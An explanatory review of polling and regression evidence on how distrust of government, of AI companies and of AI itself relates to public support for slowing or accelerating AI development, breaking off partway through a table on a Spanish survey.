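# Institutional Distrust, Political Grievance and Support for Faster AI Development

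## Trust, grievance and the question of AI's pace

Pollsters in the United States regularly ask whether artificial intelligence (AI) is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, and most Americans answer "too fast". Researchers have also spent decades measuring how far people trust governments, companies and one another, and whether they think the political system works against them. Research connecting those attitudes to opinions about AI is recent and mostly American or British. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) urged caution in applying such findings elsewhere, noting that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain.

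Distrust of institutions could lead people to want either slower or faster AI development. Someone who expects companies and officials to misuse power has a reason to want AI held back, since AI would give them more of it. But the same person might want AI sped up. If the people in charge seem corrupt or useless, a technology that displaces them can look like an improvement, and someone who distrusts regulators has a reason to want them kept out of the way. Both lines of reasoning are coherent, so it takes evidence to tell which is more common. The answer depends a good deal on which kind of distrust, and which opinion about AI, a researcher has measured.

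### Measuring trust, grievance and populism

Institutional trust is confidence that a particular institution, such as a government or a company, will act competently and in the public's interest. The best-known American survey question on trust is how often people trust the government in Washington to do what is right. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025), a compilation for the polling organisation Pew Research Center, reports that in September 2025, 2% of Americans answered "just about always" and 15% "most of the time". In 1958, 73% gave one of those two answers. By this measure most Americans are now distrustful, which matters when interpreting studies that link distrust to unusual opinions.

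Selective distrust means having low trust in one institution but higher trust in another, such as distrusting the government but trusting companies. Across-the-board distrust means having low trust in all institutions.

Generalised trust is the belief that most people can be trusted, and is distinct from trust in institutions. Surveys usually measure it by asking whether "most people can be trusted" or you can't be too careful. *Americans' Trust in One Another* (Silver, Keeter and colleagues, 2025) found that 34% of Americans chose the trusting answer in 2023–24, down from 46% in 1972.

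Political grievance is the belief that government and business harm people like oneself and serve a favoured few. It goes further than distrust, because a person can distrust officials as incompetent without feeling wronged by them. In the 2025 edition of a yearly survey on trust by Edelman, a public relations firm, 61% of respondents had a moderate or high sense of grievance, including 20% with a high sense. According to the business school IMD's *Restoring faith in leadership in the 'age of grievance'* (2025), the measure includes the belief that the system favours the rich.

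People with populist attitudes see politics as a conflict between a virtuous people and a corrupt elite, and their remedy is for the people's will to prevail. Akkerman, Mudde and Zaslove (2014), in *How populist are the people*, set out to measure such attitudes among voters and test whether those attitudes are associated with support for particular parties. Pew Research Center's *How this study measures populism* describes a shorter measure, which includes a question on whether ordinary people would do a better job than elected officials of solving the country's problems. Many people who distrust politicians would answer that ordinary people would do no better.

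### Optimism, use, regulation and pace

Different attitudes and behaviors toward AI are also easy to confuse. Optimism is an expectation that AI will do good, while use is a habit. Opposition to regulation is a view about what governments should do, and wanting a faster pace is a view about how quickly the technology should develop. Newspaper accounts tend to reduce all of these to being "for" or "against" AI, and the survey results show why that is a mistake.

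In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, people under 30 were among the heaviest users of chatbots and the most pessimistic about AI. Of this group, 48% expected AI to affect society negatively over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Yet views on AI's pace hardly varied by age. In every age group, between 61% and 65% thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to the full report (Pew Research Center, 2026). In 2024 men were 11 percentage points more likely than women to have used a chatbot. That gap had closed by 2026, but 68% of women said AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 58% of men.

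The wording of an optimism question matters too. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked about feelings rather than effects on society and found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. None of these answers implies a view on how fast AI should develop. Someone excited about AI may be happy with its current pace, and someone worried about it may think a slowdown would hand the lead to someone worse.

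Opposition to regulation is more closely related to the question of pace, and it is much more common than a wish for faster development. In a March 2026 poll of 1,000 registered voters, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked which was the bigger risk, letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43% of respondents, and strict rules were for 33%. That 33% is several times the share of Americans who say in any recent poll that AI is moving too slowly. Some of the 33% were presumably responding to the mention of China. Others may doubt that the government would write good rules, which is only indirectly a view about AI.

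Support for acceleration means wanting AI developed faster or opposing measures meant to slow it. Far more people meet the second criterion than the first. Support for restraint means wanting AI development slowed, paused or partly banned. Many rules that people call AI regulation, such as a requirement to label AI-made pictures, would barely affect the pace of development, so opposition to regulation is an imperfect sign of support for acceleration.

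### The AP-NORC poll of September 2026

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development on 24–28 September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64% thought AI technology in the US was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said it was too fast.

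Respondents had little faith in politicians to handle AI. When asked which party they trusted to do a better job of it, 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither to do a good job. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), the Associated Press's own story on the poll, carried by Fortune, reports that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. One respondent in the story, a Utah science teacher, complained that the government would let AI companies "do whatever they want", and her distrust leads her to want more regulation.

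The published totals for the two headline results do not show whether distrustful people want AI slowed. If 64% of adults think AI is moving too fast and 39% trust neither party, the share who hold both views could be anywhere from 3% to 39%. To learn whether distrust and wanting slower AI development go together, a researcher has to compare individual respondents.

### How few people want AI to go faster

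Only about 170 of the poll's 2,140 respondents (8%) want AI sped up, which seriously limits what can be learned from the poll about Americans who hold that view.

A margin of error describes how far a percentage is likely to differ from the true figure because pollsters interviewed a sample rather than everybody. AP-NORC weights its samples, counting some respondents' answers more than others' so that the sample matches the population. Weighting makes estimates less precise, by an amount statisticians call the design effect. A simple random sample of 2,140 would have a margin of about 2.1 points, but the published margin was 2.9, which implies a design effect of about 1.9. The 170 people therefore provide about as much information as 90 people in an unweighted sample, and a percentage near the middle of the scale, such as the share of them who distrust the government, has a margin of about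 10 points either way.

That estimate fits figures the pollsters have published for other surveys. NORC's *AmeriSpeak Omnibus Project Report* gives a design effect of 1.81 for a survey of the same standing panel. AP-NORC (2026) gave a margin of error of 8.7 points for a group of 219 independents in a May 2026 poll, which scales to just under 10 points for a group of 170.

With these numbers, if people who find AI too slow were more distrustful than people who find it too fast by less than about 11 percentage points, the gap would be indistinguishable from chance. The true gap would have to be around 16 points for the poll to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it. Reducing the margin of error for the "too slow" group to 3 points would require polling about 25,000 people.

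The group looks smaller still in other surveys. Fox News found that 6% of registered voters thought the use of AI was moving too slowly. In Pew Research Center's February survey, which recorded "not sure" as a separate answer, 2% (around 100 of 5,119 people) said "too slowly" and 16% were unsure. The three questions differ in wording (AI's development, its use, its advance) and the surveys took place at different times, so the "not sure" option may not explain the whole difference. Still, some people who pick "too slow" when pushed for an answer probably do not hold the view very firmly.

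Most studies deal with the shortage by measuring support for acceleration indirectly, as low support for a pause or a ban. In the AP-NORC poll, however, fewer than a quarter of the adults who did not say "too fast" said "too slow", and nearly all the rest were content with the current pace. So when a study links a trait to weaker support for a slowdown, the finding mostly describes contented people, and it remains unclear whether the trait is also linked to wanting more speed. Such data could hide a small group of distrustful people who want faster development, because far more distrustful people want restraint.

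People who distrust institutions may be less willing to answer an institution's questions. AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 7.4% for a July poll from the same panel. The poll's weights adjusted for age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and the 2024 presidential vote, but not for trust. If the most alienated people don't respond, weighting on those characteristics will not fully correct for their absence, and they are the people the second half of the puzzle is about.

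### Correlations and causes

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures move together across people. A correlation of 0 between distrust and wanting AI slowed would mean that the two have no straight-line relationship. With a correlation of 1, someone's level of distrust would predict exactly how much they want AI slowed. Correlations between political attitudes are often modest. If this one were 0.2 and both measures followed a bell curve, about 56% of the more distrustful half of the population would be keener than average on slowing AI, compared with 44% of the more trusting half, a real difference but one that would be hard to notice in conversation.

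The share of variance explained is the portion of the spread in people's answers that the predictors account for. With a single predictor, it is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.2 means 4% of the variance is explained. The other 96% comes from everything else about people, including the fact that some people fill in surveys carelessly.

Studies usually use several predictors together and report a standardised coefficient for each. The coefficient is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, associated with a one standard deviation change in that predictor when the others are held fixed. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. Because the coefficients share a unit, readers can compare the one for a five-point trust question with the one for age in years.

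These numbers don't show that any predictor is a cause. The influence may run the other way, as when someone who comes to fear AI loses faith in a government that lets companies build it. A third factor may also influence both trust and views on AI. In the United States, party is the obvious candidate, because Americans trust the government more when their own party holds the White House. By Bell's figures, 35% of Democrats and 11% of Republicans trusted the federal government in May 2024, under President Biden. In September 2025, under President Trump, 9% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans did.

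A rough calculation shows how much this can distort poll results. It assumes that the parties are equal in size, that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans think AI is moving too fast, and that within each party trust in government makes no difference to that opinion. With the 2025 trust figures, 66% of distrustful people and 60% of trusting people would say "too fast", because distrustful people would more often be Democrats. With the 2024 figures, 63% of distrustful people and 71% of trusting people would say so. A pollster would find opposite links between distrust and support for slower AI development in the two years, though party differences alone would produce both. Controlling for party removes these misleading links, but a researcher can control only for what the survey measured.

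Researchers can study a link for decades without settling which side causes the other. Americans who say most people can be trusted are twice as likely as others to trust the federal government most of the time (22% against 11%), but Silver and colleagues report no consensus on whether losing faith in institutions erodes faith in other people or the reverse. Interviewing the same people more than once helps to establish which came first. Experiments help more, because a researcher who randomly assigns what respondents read before they answer can attribute a difference in the answers to the text. However, reading a few paragraphs is a weak substitute for the years of experience that make people distrust a government.

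## Distrust of AI companies and distrust of government, measured together

People who distrust the government equally may feel differently about technology companies, and a survey that covers only one institution would miss that difference. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, measured trust in government, in AI companies and in AI itself among the same American adults, and compared all three with support for slowing AI down. People who distrusted AI companies were clearly more supportive of a slowdown. Distrust of government was much more weakly linked to slowdown support, and even the direction of that link depends on which other attitudes one controls for.

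The data come from a survey of 1,099 adults reported in *Public Opinion on AI Safety* (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023). The survey ran between May and July 2023, little more than six months after ChatGPT's release. It was a one-time supplement to Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS), a survey series run by the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation. Respondents came from commercial online panels and closely matched the census on age, gender, region, ethnicity, education and income.

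### The questions

Respondents read that "AI systems include many different parts" and rated how much they trusted each part, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much). The parts were training data, the algorithm, output, companies, engineers and governments. Trust in governments averaged 3.09 and trust in companies 3.42, both below the midpoint of 4.

The question asks about governments in an unusual way, as one component of AI, so people might answer it differently from the usual question about trusting Washington to do what is right. One result suggests that they did. Respondents who used AI or read about it more often also rated governments higher, with a correlation of 0.42, almost the same as the correlation for companies. Using a chatbot seems unlikely to make people trust government in general, so the rating may partly reflect how they feel about AI.

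For companies, Bullock and colleagues averaged the rating with answers to two more questions: whether the creators of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, put safety over profits, and whether the creators of an AI can control all its current and future versions. "No" scored 1, "not sure" 4 and "yes" 7. According to the Sentience Institute, 23% of adults trusted companies to put safety first and 27% trusted creators to keep control. The average and spread of the safety answers imply that about half of respondents said "no" and roughly a quarter were unsure.

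The measure of trust in AI averages agreement with the statement "I trust chatbots" and with the same statement about large language models, robots and game-playing AI.

Two scales from 1 to 7 measured support for restraining AI development. The slowdown scale averages support for public campaigns to slow AI development, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation (reverse-scored). The ban scale averages support for a ban on AI smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres large enough to train it, and a global ban on developing sentience in AI. Average support was 4.79 for a slowdown and 4.71 for bans.

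Two of the three slowdown statements mention government regulation. Someone who strongly wants AI slowed but has no confidence in regulators would score lower on this scale than someone who shares that view of AI's pace and trusts regulators. That alone could produce a link between trust in government and support for a slowdown. Like most such studies, this one measures support for acceleration only as opposition to slowing AI.

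### A link that changes sign

When each kind of trust is considered separately, people with less trust in government, AI companies or AI itself tend to support a slowdown more. The correlation between trust and support for a slowdown is −0.28 for government, −0.41 for companies and −0.46 for AI. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of −0.41 means that about 63% of the half of people who trust companies less support a slowdown more than average, compared with 37% of the half who trust them more.

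Trust in government, trust in companies and trust in AI overlap heavily. The correlation is 0.68 between government and companies, 0.62 between government and AI, and 0.67 between companies and AI. Someone who trusts government therefore tends to trust companies and AI too, and either of those attitudes could be the real reason they don't want a slowdown.

A regression can separate them, and the six correlations above are enough to calculate the standardised coefficients, which are about +0.11 for trust in government, −0.24 for trust in companies and −0.37 for trust in AI. Bullock and colleagues published similar values of +0.09, −0.21 and −0.38, although their analysis also controlled for age, gender, income, education, ethnicity, political orientation and exposure to AI.

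Among people with equal trust in companies and in AI, the association with trust in government reverses, and those who trust government more are slightly more in favour of slowing AI down. Statisticians call this suppression, which occurs when a predictor's link to an outcome strengthens or changes sign once a correlated predictor is held fixed.

The original −0.28 is the sum of three parts. The first is the coefficient for trust in government itself, +0.11. People who trust government also tend to trust companies, so the second part is 0.68 times the company coefficient, or −0.16. The third is 0.62 times the coefficient for trust in AI, or −0.23.

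+0.11 − 0.16 − 0.23 = −0.28

So people who distrust government favour a slowdown because most of them distrust companies and AI as well.

The government coefficient of +0.09 is small, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.17, and it depends on holding both trust in companies and trust in AI fixed. Calculated from the correlations, the coefficient is almost exactly zero when only trust in companies is held fixed, and about +0.01 when only trust in AI is held fixed.

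Whether to hold trust in AI fixed is a judgement call. If trusting OpenAI leads people to trust chatbots, holding trust in chatbots fixed removes part of the effect of trust in companies. But if the government rating partly reflects enthusiasm for AI, holding trust in AI fixed removes that enthusiasm and leaves a measure closer to trust in government itself.

The question format may also have inflated the correlation of 0.68 between the two. Respondents rated governments and companies on identical sliders in the same list, and a bored respondent may set every slider to the same value. If the true correlation were 0.50 and the others were unchanged, the government coefficient would drop from +0.11 to about +0.03, and the company coefficient would remain negative.

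### Four profiles

The table below uses the published coefficients to estimate how support for a slowdown varies with different combinations of trust. "Low" means one standard deviation below the average and "high" means one standard deviation above it. The first column of estimates assumes that everyone has average trust in AI. The second assumes the level of trust in AI typical of people with each combination, as estimated from the correlations. The last column shows the share of people who would be on the same side of each average as the profile if both measures followed a bell curve.

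| Trust in government | Trust in companies | Slowdown support, average trust in AI (SD) | Slowdown support, typical trust in AI (SD) | Share of people on these sides of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | +0.12 | +0.41 | 37% |
| Low | High | −0.30 | −0.36 | 13% |
| High | Low | +0.30 | +0.36 | 13% |
| High | High | −0.12 | −0.41 | 37% |

Among people with average trust in AI, those who distrust companies but trust government support a slowdown most strongly. They have a reason to want AI slowed and some faith in the government that would slow it. People who distrust both are only mildly in favour of a slowdown.

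That second result is misleading about real people, because those who trust neither governments nor companies rarely have average trust in AI. At a realistic level of trust in AI, they support a slowdown about as strongly as people who distrust only companies. In both columns, support for a slowdown is above average in the two profiles with low trust in companies and below average in the two with high trust.

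People who distrust government but trust AI companies seem the most likely to support acceleration. The estimates put their support for slowing AI below average, but only by 0.36 standard deviations, or a little under 0.6 of a point. That lowers the average from 4.8 to about 4.2 on the seven-point scale, still just above the midpoint, so the typical member of this group is lukewarm about slowing AI and not opposed to it.

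Very few people would fit the extreme version of this profile. About 13% would be below average on trust in government and above average on trust in companies, but fewer than one in a thousand would be a full standard deviation low on the first and high on the second. That is about one person in a sample of 1,099, whereas about 8%, or nearly 90 respondents, would be a full standard deviation low on both. The estimate for the rare profile therefore rests on extending a straight line from everyone else's answers. Bullock and colleagues' model has a separate coefficient for each kind of trust and no interaction terms, so it could not have detected any distinctive enthusiasm for AI that comes from distrusting government while trusting companies.

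Distrust of both AI companies and government, the more common combination, appears in other research too. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, which draws on 218 studies from 2014 to 2023, found that the American and British publics support AI regulation but trust neither technology companies nor governments to carry it out effectively on their own.

### Trusting a government and thinking it has power

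Bullock and colleagues presented the coefficient of +0.09 as a robustness check. Their main analysis used a three-question index of trust in government, which had a much larger coefficient for slowdown support, +0.23. Anyone who cites the study for the claim that trust in government raises support for slowing AI is probably citing the +0.23 figure.

Only one of the three questions is about trust. The other two are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI development and whether they have the power to enforce such rules effectively. A person can believe that a government is powerful but untrustworthy, and many respondents apparently did. Judging by the published average and spread, about half said that governments have the power to regulate AI, while the average rating for trusting them was only 3.09 out of 7.

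Estimated roughly from the published figures, the two power questions have an average correlation of only about 0.3 with the trust question and about +0.06 with support for a slowdown. The trust question correlates with slowdown support at −0.28. Averaging the questions into one index nearly cancels these opposite tendencies, so the index's correlation with slowdown support is −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Holding trust in companies and in AI fixed removes the negative part, and the index then has a coefficient of +0.23.

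The large coefficient therefore mostly shows that people who think governments are able to regulate AI are more willing to ask them to. That is plausible and useful, but it is weak evidence about people who think governments are corrupt. Bullock and colleagues described the index as a proxy for governments' competence to manage AI and cautioned against overinterpreting it. The single item is a better measure of distrust, despite its strange wording.

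### Perceived risk as an intermediate step

Distrust of companies could make people want AI slowed in at least two ways. It could make them want someone to supervise the companies, whatever they think of the product. Bullock and colleagues cite earlier research on fossil fuels, which found that people who trusted the industry less were more supportive of regulating it. Distrust could also make AI seem more dangerous, because the same chatbot is more worrying if people think its maker cuts corners on safety.

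The study's three-step design gives some evidence on the second possibility. The first step used demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI to predict support for a slowdown and for bans. These factors explained 8% of the variance in slowdown support. Women and older people were somewhat more supportive of a slowdown, and people with more exposure to AI were less supportive. Political orientation made no difference to slowdown support, although conservatives were more in favour of bans. Adding the three kinds of trust in the second step raised the variance explained to 25% in the version with the single government question. Exposure to AI then no longer made a difference, which suggests that people familiar with AI resist a slowdown mainly because they trust AI more.

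The third step added perceived risk, measured as the average response to four statements: that AI may harm the respondent personally, that it may harm people in the USA, that it may harm future generations, and that it is likely to cause human extinction. The variance explained rose again, to 44%.

| | Correlation with slowdown support | Slowdown coefficient without risk | Slowdown coefficient with risk | Ban coefficient without risk | Ban coefficient with risk |
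|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government (one question) | −0.28 | +0.09 | +0.08 | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Trust in companies | −0.41 | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.07 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI | −0.46 | −0.38 | −0.18 | −0.40 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | +0.60 | | +0.51 | | +0.61 |

Holding perceived risk fixed halves the coefficient for companies, from −0.21 to −0.10. If distrust of companies makes people see AI as more dangerous, and seeing AI as dangerous makes them want it slowed, then perceived risk accounts for about half of the link. The coefficient for government barely changes, so any effect of trust in government seems to work through something other than perceived risk, possibly doubts about whether regulation works.

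The coefficients would look the same if the influence ran the other way. Someone who reads about AI causing human extinction may conclude that a company building it anyway can't be trusted. In that case fear is partly causing the distrust of companies, and −0.10 is the better estimate of the effect of distrust. If distrust comes before fear, −0.21 is the better estimate.

The questions also overlap. Doubting that an AI's creators can control its future versions counts as low trust in companies, but it is also close to a belief about risk. In addition, agreeing with any of the risk statements indicates worry, and agreeing with any of the ban statements indicates support, so respondents who tend to agree with everything will score high on both. This probably inflates the coefficient of +0.61 between risk and bans. The slowdown scale is partly protected because one of its statements is reversed.

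Trust in companies hardly predicts support for bans once trust in AI is held fixed. The ban statements are about whether certain machines should exist at all, and a person can think nobody should build smarter-than-human AI without having any particular opinion of OpenAI. Distrust of companies is better established as a predictor of wanting a slowdown than of wanting a ban.

### Limits of the 2023 survey

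Bullock and colleagues ran no experiment and said their data could not test for causes. They tested their hypotheses on existing data, although the survey's methods were public in advance. They also noted that the questionnaire's focus on AI's risks and safety may have influenced people's answers. A respondent who has just considered human extinction may be more likely than usual to distrust a technology company.

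Respondents from online panels aren't always careful. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed people through Dynata, one of the firms that supplied respondents for the 2023 survey. Among their American respondents, 43.5% failed a demanding attention check, in which the text of a question about news sources told people to select only "Radio" and "TikTok". Random carelessness usually weakens correlations, but it can strengthen them on a list of identical sliders.

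The choice of panel also affects the results. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) compares answers to the same questions in the 2024 wave of AIMS from 1,099 Americans recruited through the usual commercial panels and 1,510 recruited through Prolific, a platform academics often use. The two samples gave significantly different answers on 82% of the items. For example, 66% of the commercial sample and 57% of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI. The Prolific respondents also saw less risk in AI, even after the researchers controlled for demographics. Since perceived risk is closely tied to both trust and slowdown support, a replication on Prolific could produce different coefficients for reasons unrelated to trust. The 2024 report concentrates on moral concern for AI and perceived threat, so it does not update the trust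 results.

The party whose supporters trust the federal government more has changed since 2023. The regressions controlled for how liberal or conservative people were, which removes some of this problem, but a survey today would find a different group of people trusting the government. The large negative link for companies seems more likely to have lasted, since it doesn't depend on who is president, but nobody has published a direct replication.

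### Newer evidence on trust

Among newer studies, Lundgren and Tallberg's comes closest to a test. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" on a scale from 1 to 7, and also rated their confidence in their government and in technology companies. Average agreement was 5.28 overall and 5.40 in the United States.

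With perceived risk, demographics and ideology held fixed, people with high trust in technology companies agreed with regulation slightly more than people with low trust, by 0.13 of a point. Agreement was also slightly higher among people with high trust in government, by 0.12, but neither difference was statistically significant. People who saw AI as a high risk agreed more strongly, by 0.63 of a point. In an alternative analysis, which looked only at whether people agreed at all, the difference for technology companies was significant, and people who trusted them were more likely to support regulation.

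This seems to contradict the 2023 results only weakly. Agreeing that "AI requires regulation" is a much milder position than wanting AI slowed, and someone who trusts technology companies can easily accept rules that don't affect the pace of development. Lundgren and Tallberg also held perceived risk fixed, which in the 2023 data halved the company coefficient for a slowdown. Still, their results are a reason not to treat distrust of companies as a general predictor of wanting regulation.

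Opinions about who should write the rules did vary with trust. Lundgren and Tallberg showed each respondent nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, whose features varied at random, and recorded which proposal in each pair the respondent preferred. People with high trust in government had a stronger preference for rules developed by government authorities rather than technology firms. People with high trust in technology companies had a weaker preference, but still leaned slightly towards government. The researchers had not planned these comparisons in advance and described them as exploratory.

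Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a report on a survey with Bentley University, found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but higher than in 2023 and 2024. The question covers any business that uses AI, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2023 questions about the companies that build it.

If distrust of companies leads people to want AI slowed, the groups that trust businesses least should be the most likely to say AI is developing too fast. This roughly holds for the political parties. Republicans were the political group most likely to trust businesses in the Gallup survey, at 35%, and they were less likely than Democrats to say AI is moving too fast in the AP-NORC poll.

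Young adults don't fit the pattern, because a large fall in their trust has not, so far, made them stand out as supporters of slower AI development. Among adults under 30, trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20% in one year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Yet in Pew's February 2026 survey, people under 30 were no more likely than older adults to say that AI was advancing too quickly. The comparison is limited because the surveys took place at different times and asked different questions, and young people differ from older adults in many other ways, including how much they use chatbots.

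## Why people who distrust government still ask it to regulate AI

Most Americans distrust the federal government, and most also think it should do more about AI. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports on a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026. In that survey, 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI and 8% said it had done too much. The centre ran a second wave in June and July with 1,320 adults, 1,241 of whom had also answered the first. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68% now said "too little", an increase small enough to be due to chance.

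In September 2025, according to Bell, only 17% of Americans trusted the federal government to do what is right at least most of the time. Unless that number has since risen a lot, at least about half of American adults both distrust the government and think it has regulated AI too little. But none of the Annenberg questions on AI are about trust, so they can't show whether distrustful people are more or less likely than others to want rules. Researchers have proposed theories that predict opposite answers.

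### Trust as a precondition

Hetherington (2006) argued in *Why Trust Matters* that American policy had become more conservative since the 1960s because the public had lost faith in the federal government, not because the public had become more conservative. Someone can want less poverty and still oppose a programme to reduce it if they expect the government to waste the money.

Trust in government should matter most to people who have to give something up to support a policy. In an interview with Good Authority, a political science website, Hetherington and his co-author Thomas Rudolph used the Iraq war as an example. Conservatives already leaned towards military action, so they could support President Bush's policy without going against their principles. Liberals had to go against theirs, so their support depended on how much they trusted the government. With AI, the people in the liberals'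 position would be those who dislike regulation in general, or who expect to lose money or a useful tool if AI slows down.

Evidence from other policies gives this theory modest support at best. Across 61 papers, political trust has an average correlation of about 0.06 with support for public spending and about 0.09 with support for environmental policy. Experiments support the theory less. Peyton (2020), in *Does Trust in Government Increase Support for Redistribution?*, used three survey experiments about political corruption to produce large increases in trust. Support for redistribution hardly changed, and the estimated effects were no larger than those from two placebo experiments. A brief increase in trust may not have the same effect as years of good government, but redistribution is one of the policies political scientists have most often applied the theory to.

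The logic also has a gap. Devine (2026), in conference slides on trust and democracy, described the expectations that follow from this logic as conflicting and contradictory. In the case of AI, one reason for the conflict is that leaving it unregulated means leaving it to companies, which a person who distrusts the government may distrust even more.

### Distrust as a source of demand

Aghion, Algan and colleagues (2010) built an economic model around that possibility in *Regulation and Distrust* to explain why people in countries with bad governments ask for more government intervention.

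In the model, people grow up either honest ("civic") or dishonest ("uncivic") and can then start a business. Each business produces something worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, so the average is ½. Honest owners harm nobody, but dishonest owners pollute, cheat or sell dangerous goods, and each does an amount of harm *e* to society. The model assumes *e* is greater than 1, so every dishonest business does more harm than good.

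People then vote on whether officials should control who may open a business. Officials are, on average, as honest as everyone else, and they can't tell honest applicants from dishonest ones. An honest official turns everybody down because the possible harm is large. A dishonest official sells permission for a bribe of ½, the price that brings in the most money. Honest applicants refuse to pay, so a business opens only when a dishonest applicant meets a dishonest official and expects to earn more than the bribe.

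If α is the share of people who are honest, society's net output is approximately:

- without regulation: ½ − (1 − α)*e*
- with regulation: ½(1 − α)²(¾ − *e*)

The ¾ is the average output of the businesses that can afford the bribe. (The first formula omits a tiny bonus for honest producers, which the economists included to break ties.) If the state bans all private business, net output is 0. The table shows the results when *e* is 2.

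| Share of people who are honest | No regulation | Regulation | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | +0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 0% | −1.50 | −0.63 | 0 |

With these numbers, voters choose regulation unless more than about 73% of people are honest. When half are dishonest, regulation is corrupt and only cheats get permits. But it still cuts the share of the population running dishonest businesses from 50% to 12.5%, because many cheats can't afford the bribe or meet an official who won't take one. A total ban would be better still. As Aghion and colleagues put it, "Government is bad, but business is worse," so people want even more state control than they have, even though they know that officials take bribes.

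Regulation also rewards dishonesty, since only dishonest people collect bribes or buy permits. Both corrupt and honest societies can last indefinitely, because families raise their children for the society they expect. Those who expect corruption raise dishonest children, who keep the society corrupt and heavily regulated, while those who expect honesty raise honest children, who see no need for regulation.

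How well this applies to AI depends on two assumptions. The first is that a bad business does more damage than any business does good. People who think AI could cause a catastrophe would agree, but those who worry mainly about misleading chatbot answers might not. The second is that a corrupt regulator still keeps out many bad businesses. In the model, the applicants with the most to gain from paying get through. In AI, these would probably be the largest developers, whose systems also worry people most. A regulator that stopped only small start-ups would give the public little protection, which would remove most of the reason people in the model have for wanting corrupt regulation.

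### The evidence across countries

Aghion and colleagues compared up to 57 countries and found that those where people generally trust each other less require more steps to open a business legally. Distrust alone accounted for 32% of the variation in the number of steps. With income, education and population held fixed, a country where distrust was 10 percentage points higher had about 15% more steps. The pattern did not hold among poor countries, partly because some former communist countries had low trust and little regulation.

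The number of steps measures how much regulation a country has. To find out whether its people want regulation, the economists used the World Values Survey, an international survey of social attitudes. Respondents placed their views on a scale from 1 to 10 between the government taking more responsibility and people providing for themselves. Among people of the same country, age, gender, education and income, those with no confidence at all in major companies favoured government responsibility by 0.20 of a point more. For people with no confidence in civil servants, the difference was 0.03, which was indistinguishable from zero.

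Both differences are small, but the second fits poorly with Hetherington's theory, which predicts that people who distrust officials will want less from them. It doesn't strongly support the rival theory either, because distrust of officials didn't clearly increase the demand for government. Distrust did seem to increase that demand in a 2006 survey of former communist countries. People who distrusted the government there were 3.2 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy, compared with 7.8 points for those who distrusted foreign companies. But Aghion and colleagues tested each kind of distrust in a separate regression, so some of the 3.2 points could come from people who distrust companies as well. The same overlap made distrust of government look important in the 2023 American data on AI.

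Czeglédi (2022), in *Why does the confidence in companies, but not the confidence in the government…*, avoided this problem by including both kinds of confidence in every regression. He ran 289 regressions, one for each country in each wave of the combined World and European Values surveys, covering 113 countries. The outcome was support for state intervention in markets, measured with three questions. In each wave, the average standardised coefficient for confidence in companies was between −0.03 and −0.08, so people who trusted companies less wanted more intervention. The average for confidence in government was between −0.01 and +0.02, and was never distinguishable from zero.

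The coefficients behind that average of zero vary a lot. Confidence in government had a statistically significant coefficient in 123 of the 289 regressions, when chance alone would produce about 14. It was positive in 57, as Hetherington's theory predicts, and negative in the other 66. In some places people seem to need to trust government before they want it to intervene, while in others trust seems to make them feel less need for intervention.

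In Aghion and colleagues' model, voters weigh bad businesses against bad officials. Czeglédi suggests instead that people judge markets by companies' motives and mostly forget that regulation can fail too. If he is right, distrustful people ask for regulation because they haven't thought much about who would carry it out, and reminding them that it can fail might change their minds.

### Tests on AI in Spain and New Zealand

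In *Citizens' Preferences for Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Spain*, Miranda Olivares, Plaza-Colodro and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,269 adults online in April 2025, with quotas for age, gender and education. They measured trust in government at several levels and asked respondents to rate from 0 to 10 how far they favoured rules on AI to guard against social, economic and ethical harm. The average rating was 6.88 (standard deviation 3.02), and a third chose 10.

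The coefficients below come from a single regression and are not standardised. Each is the change in support, in points, for a one-point increase in the predictor. The last column compares people at the top and bottom of the predictor's scale.

| Predictor | Scale | Coefficient | Difference from bottom to top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the Spanish Congress | 0–10 | −0.007 (not significant) | −0.1 |
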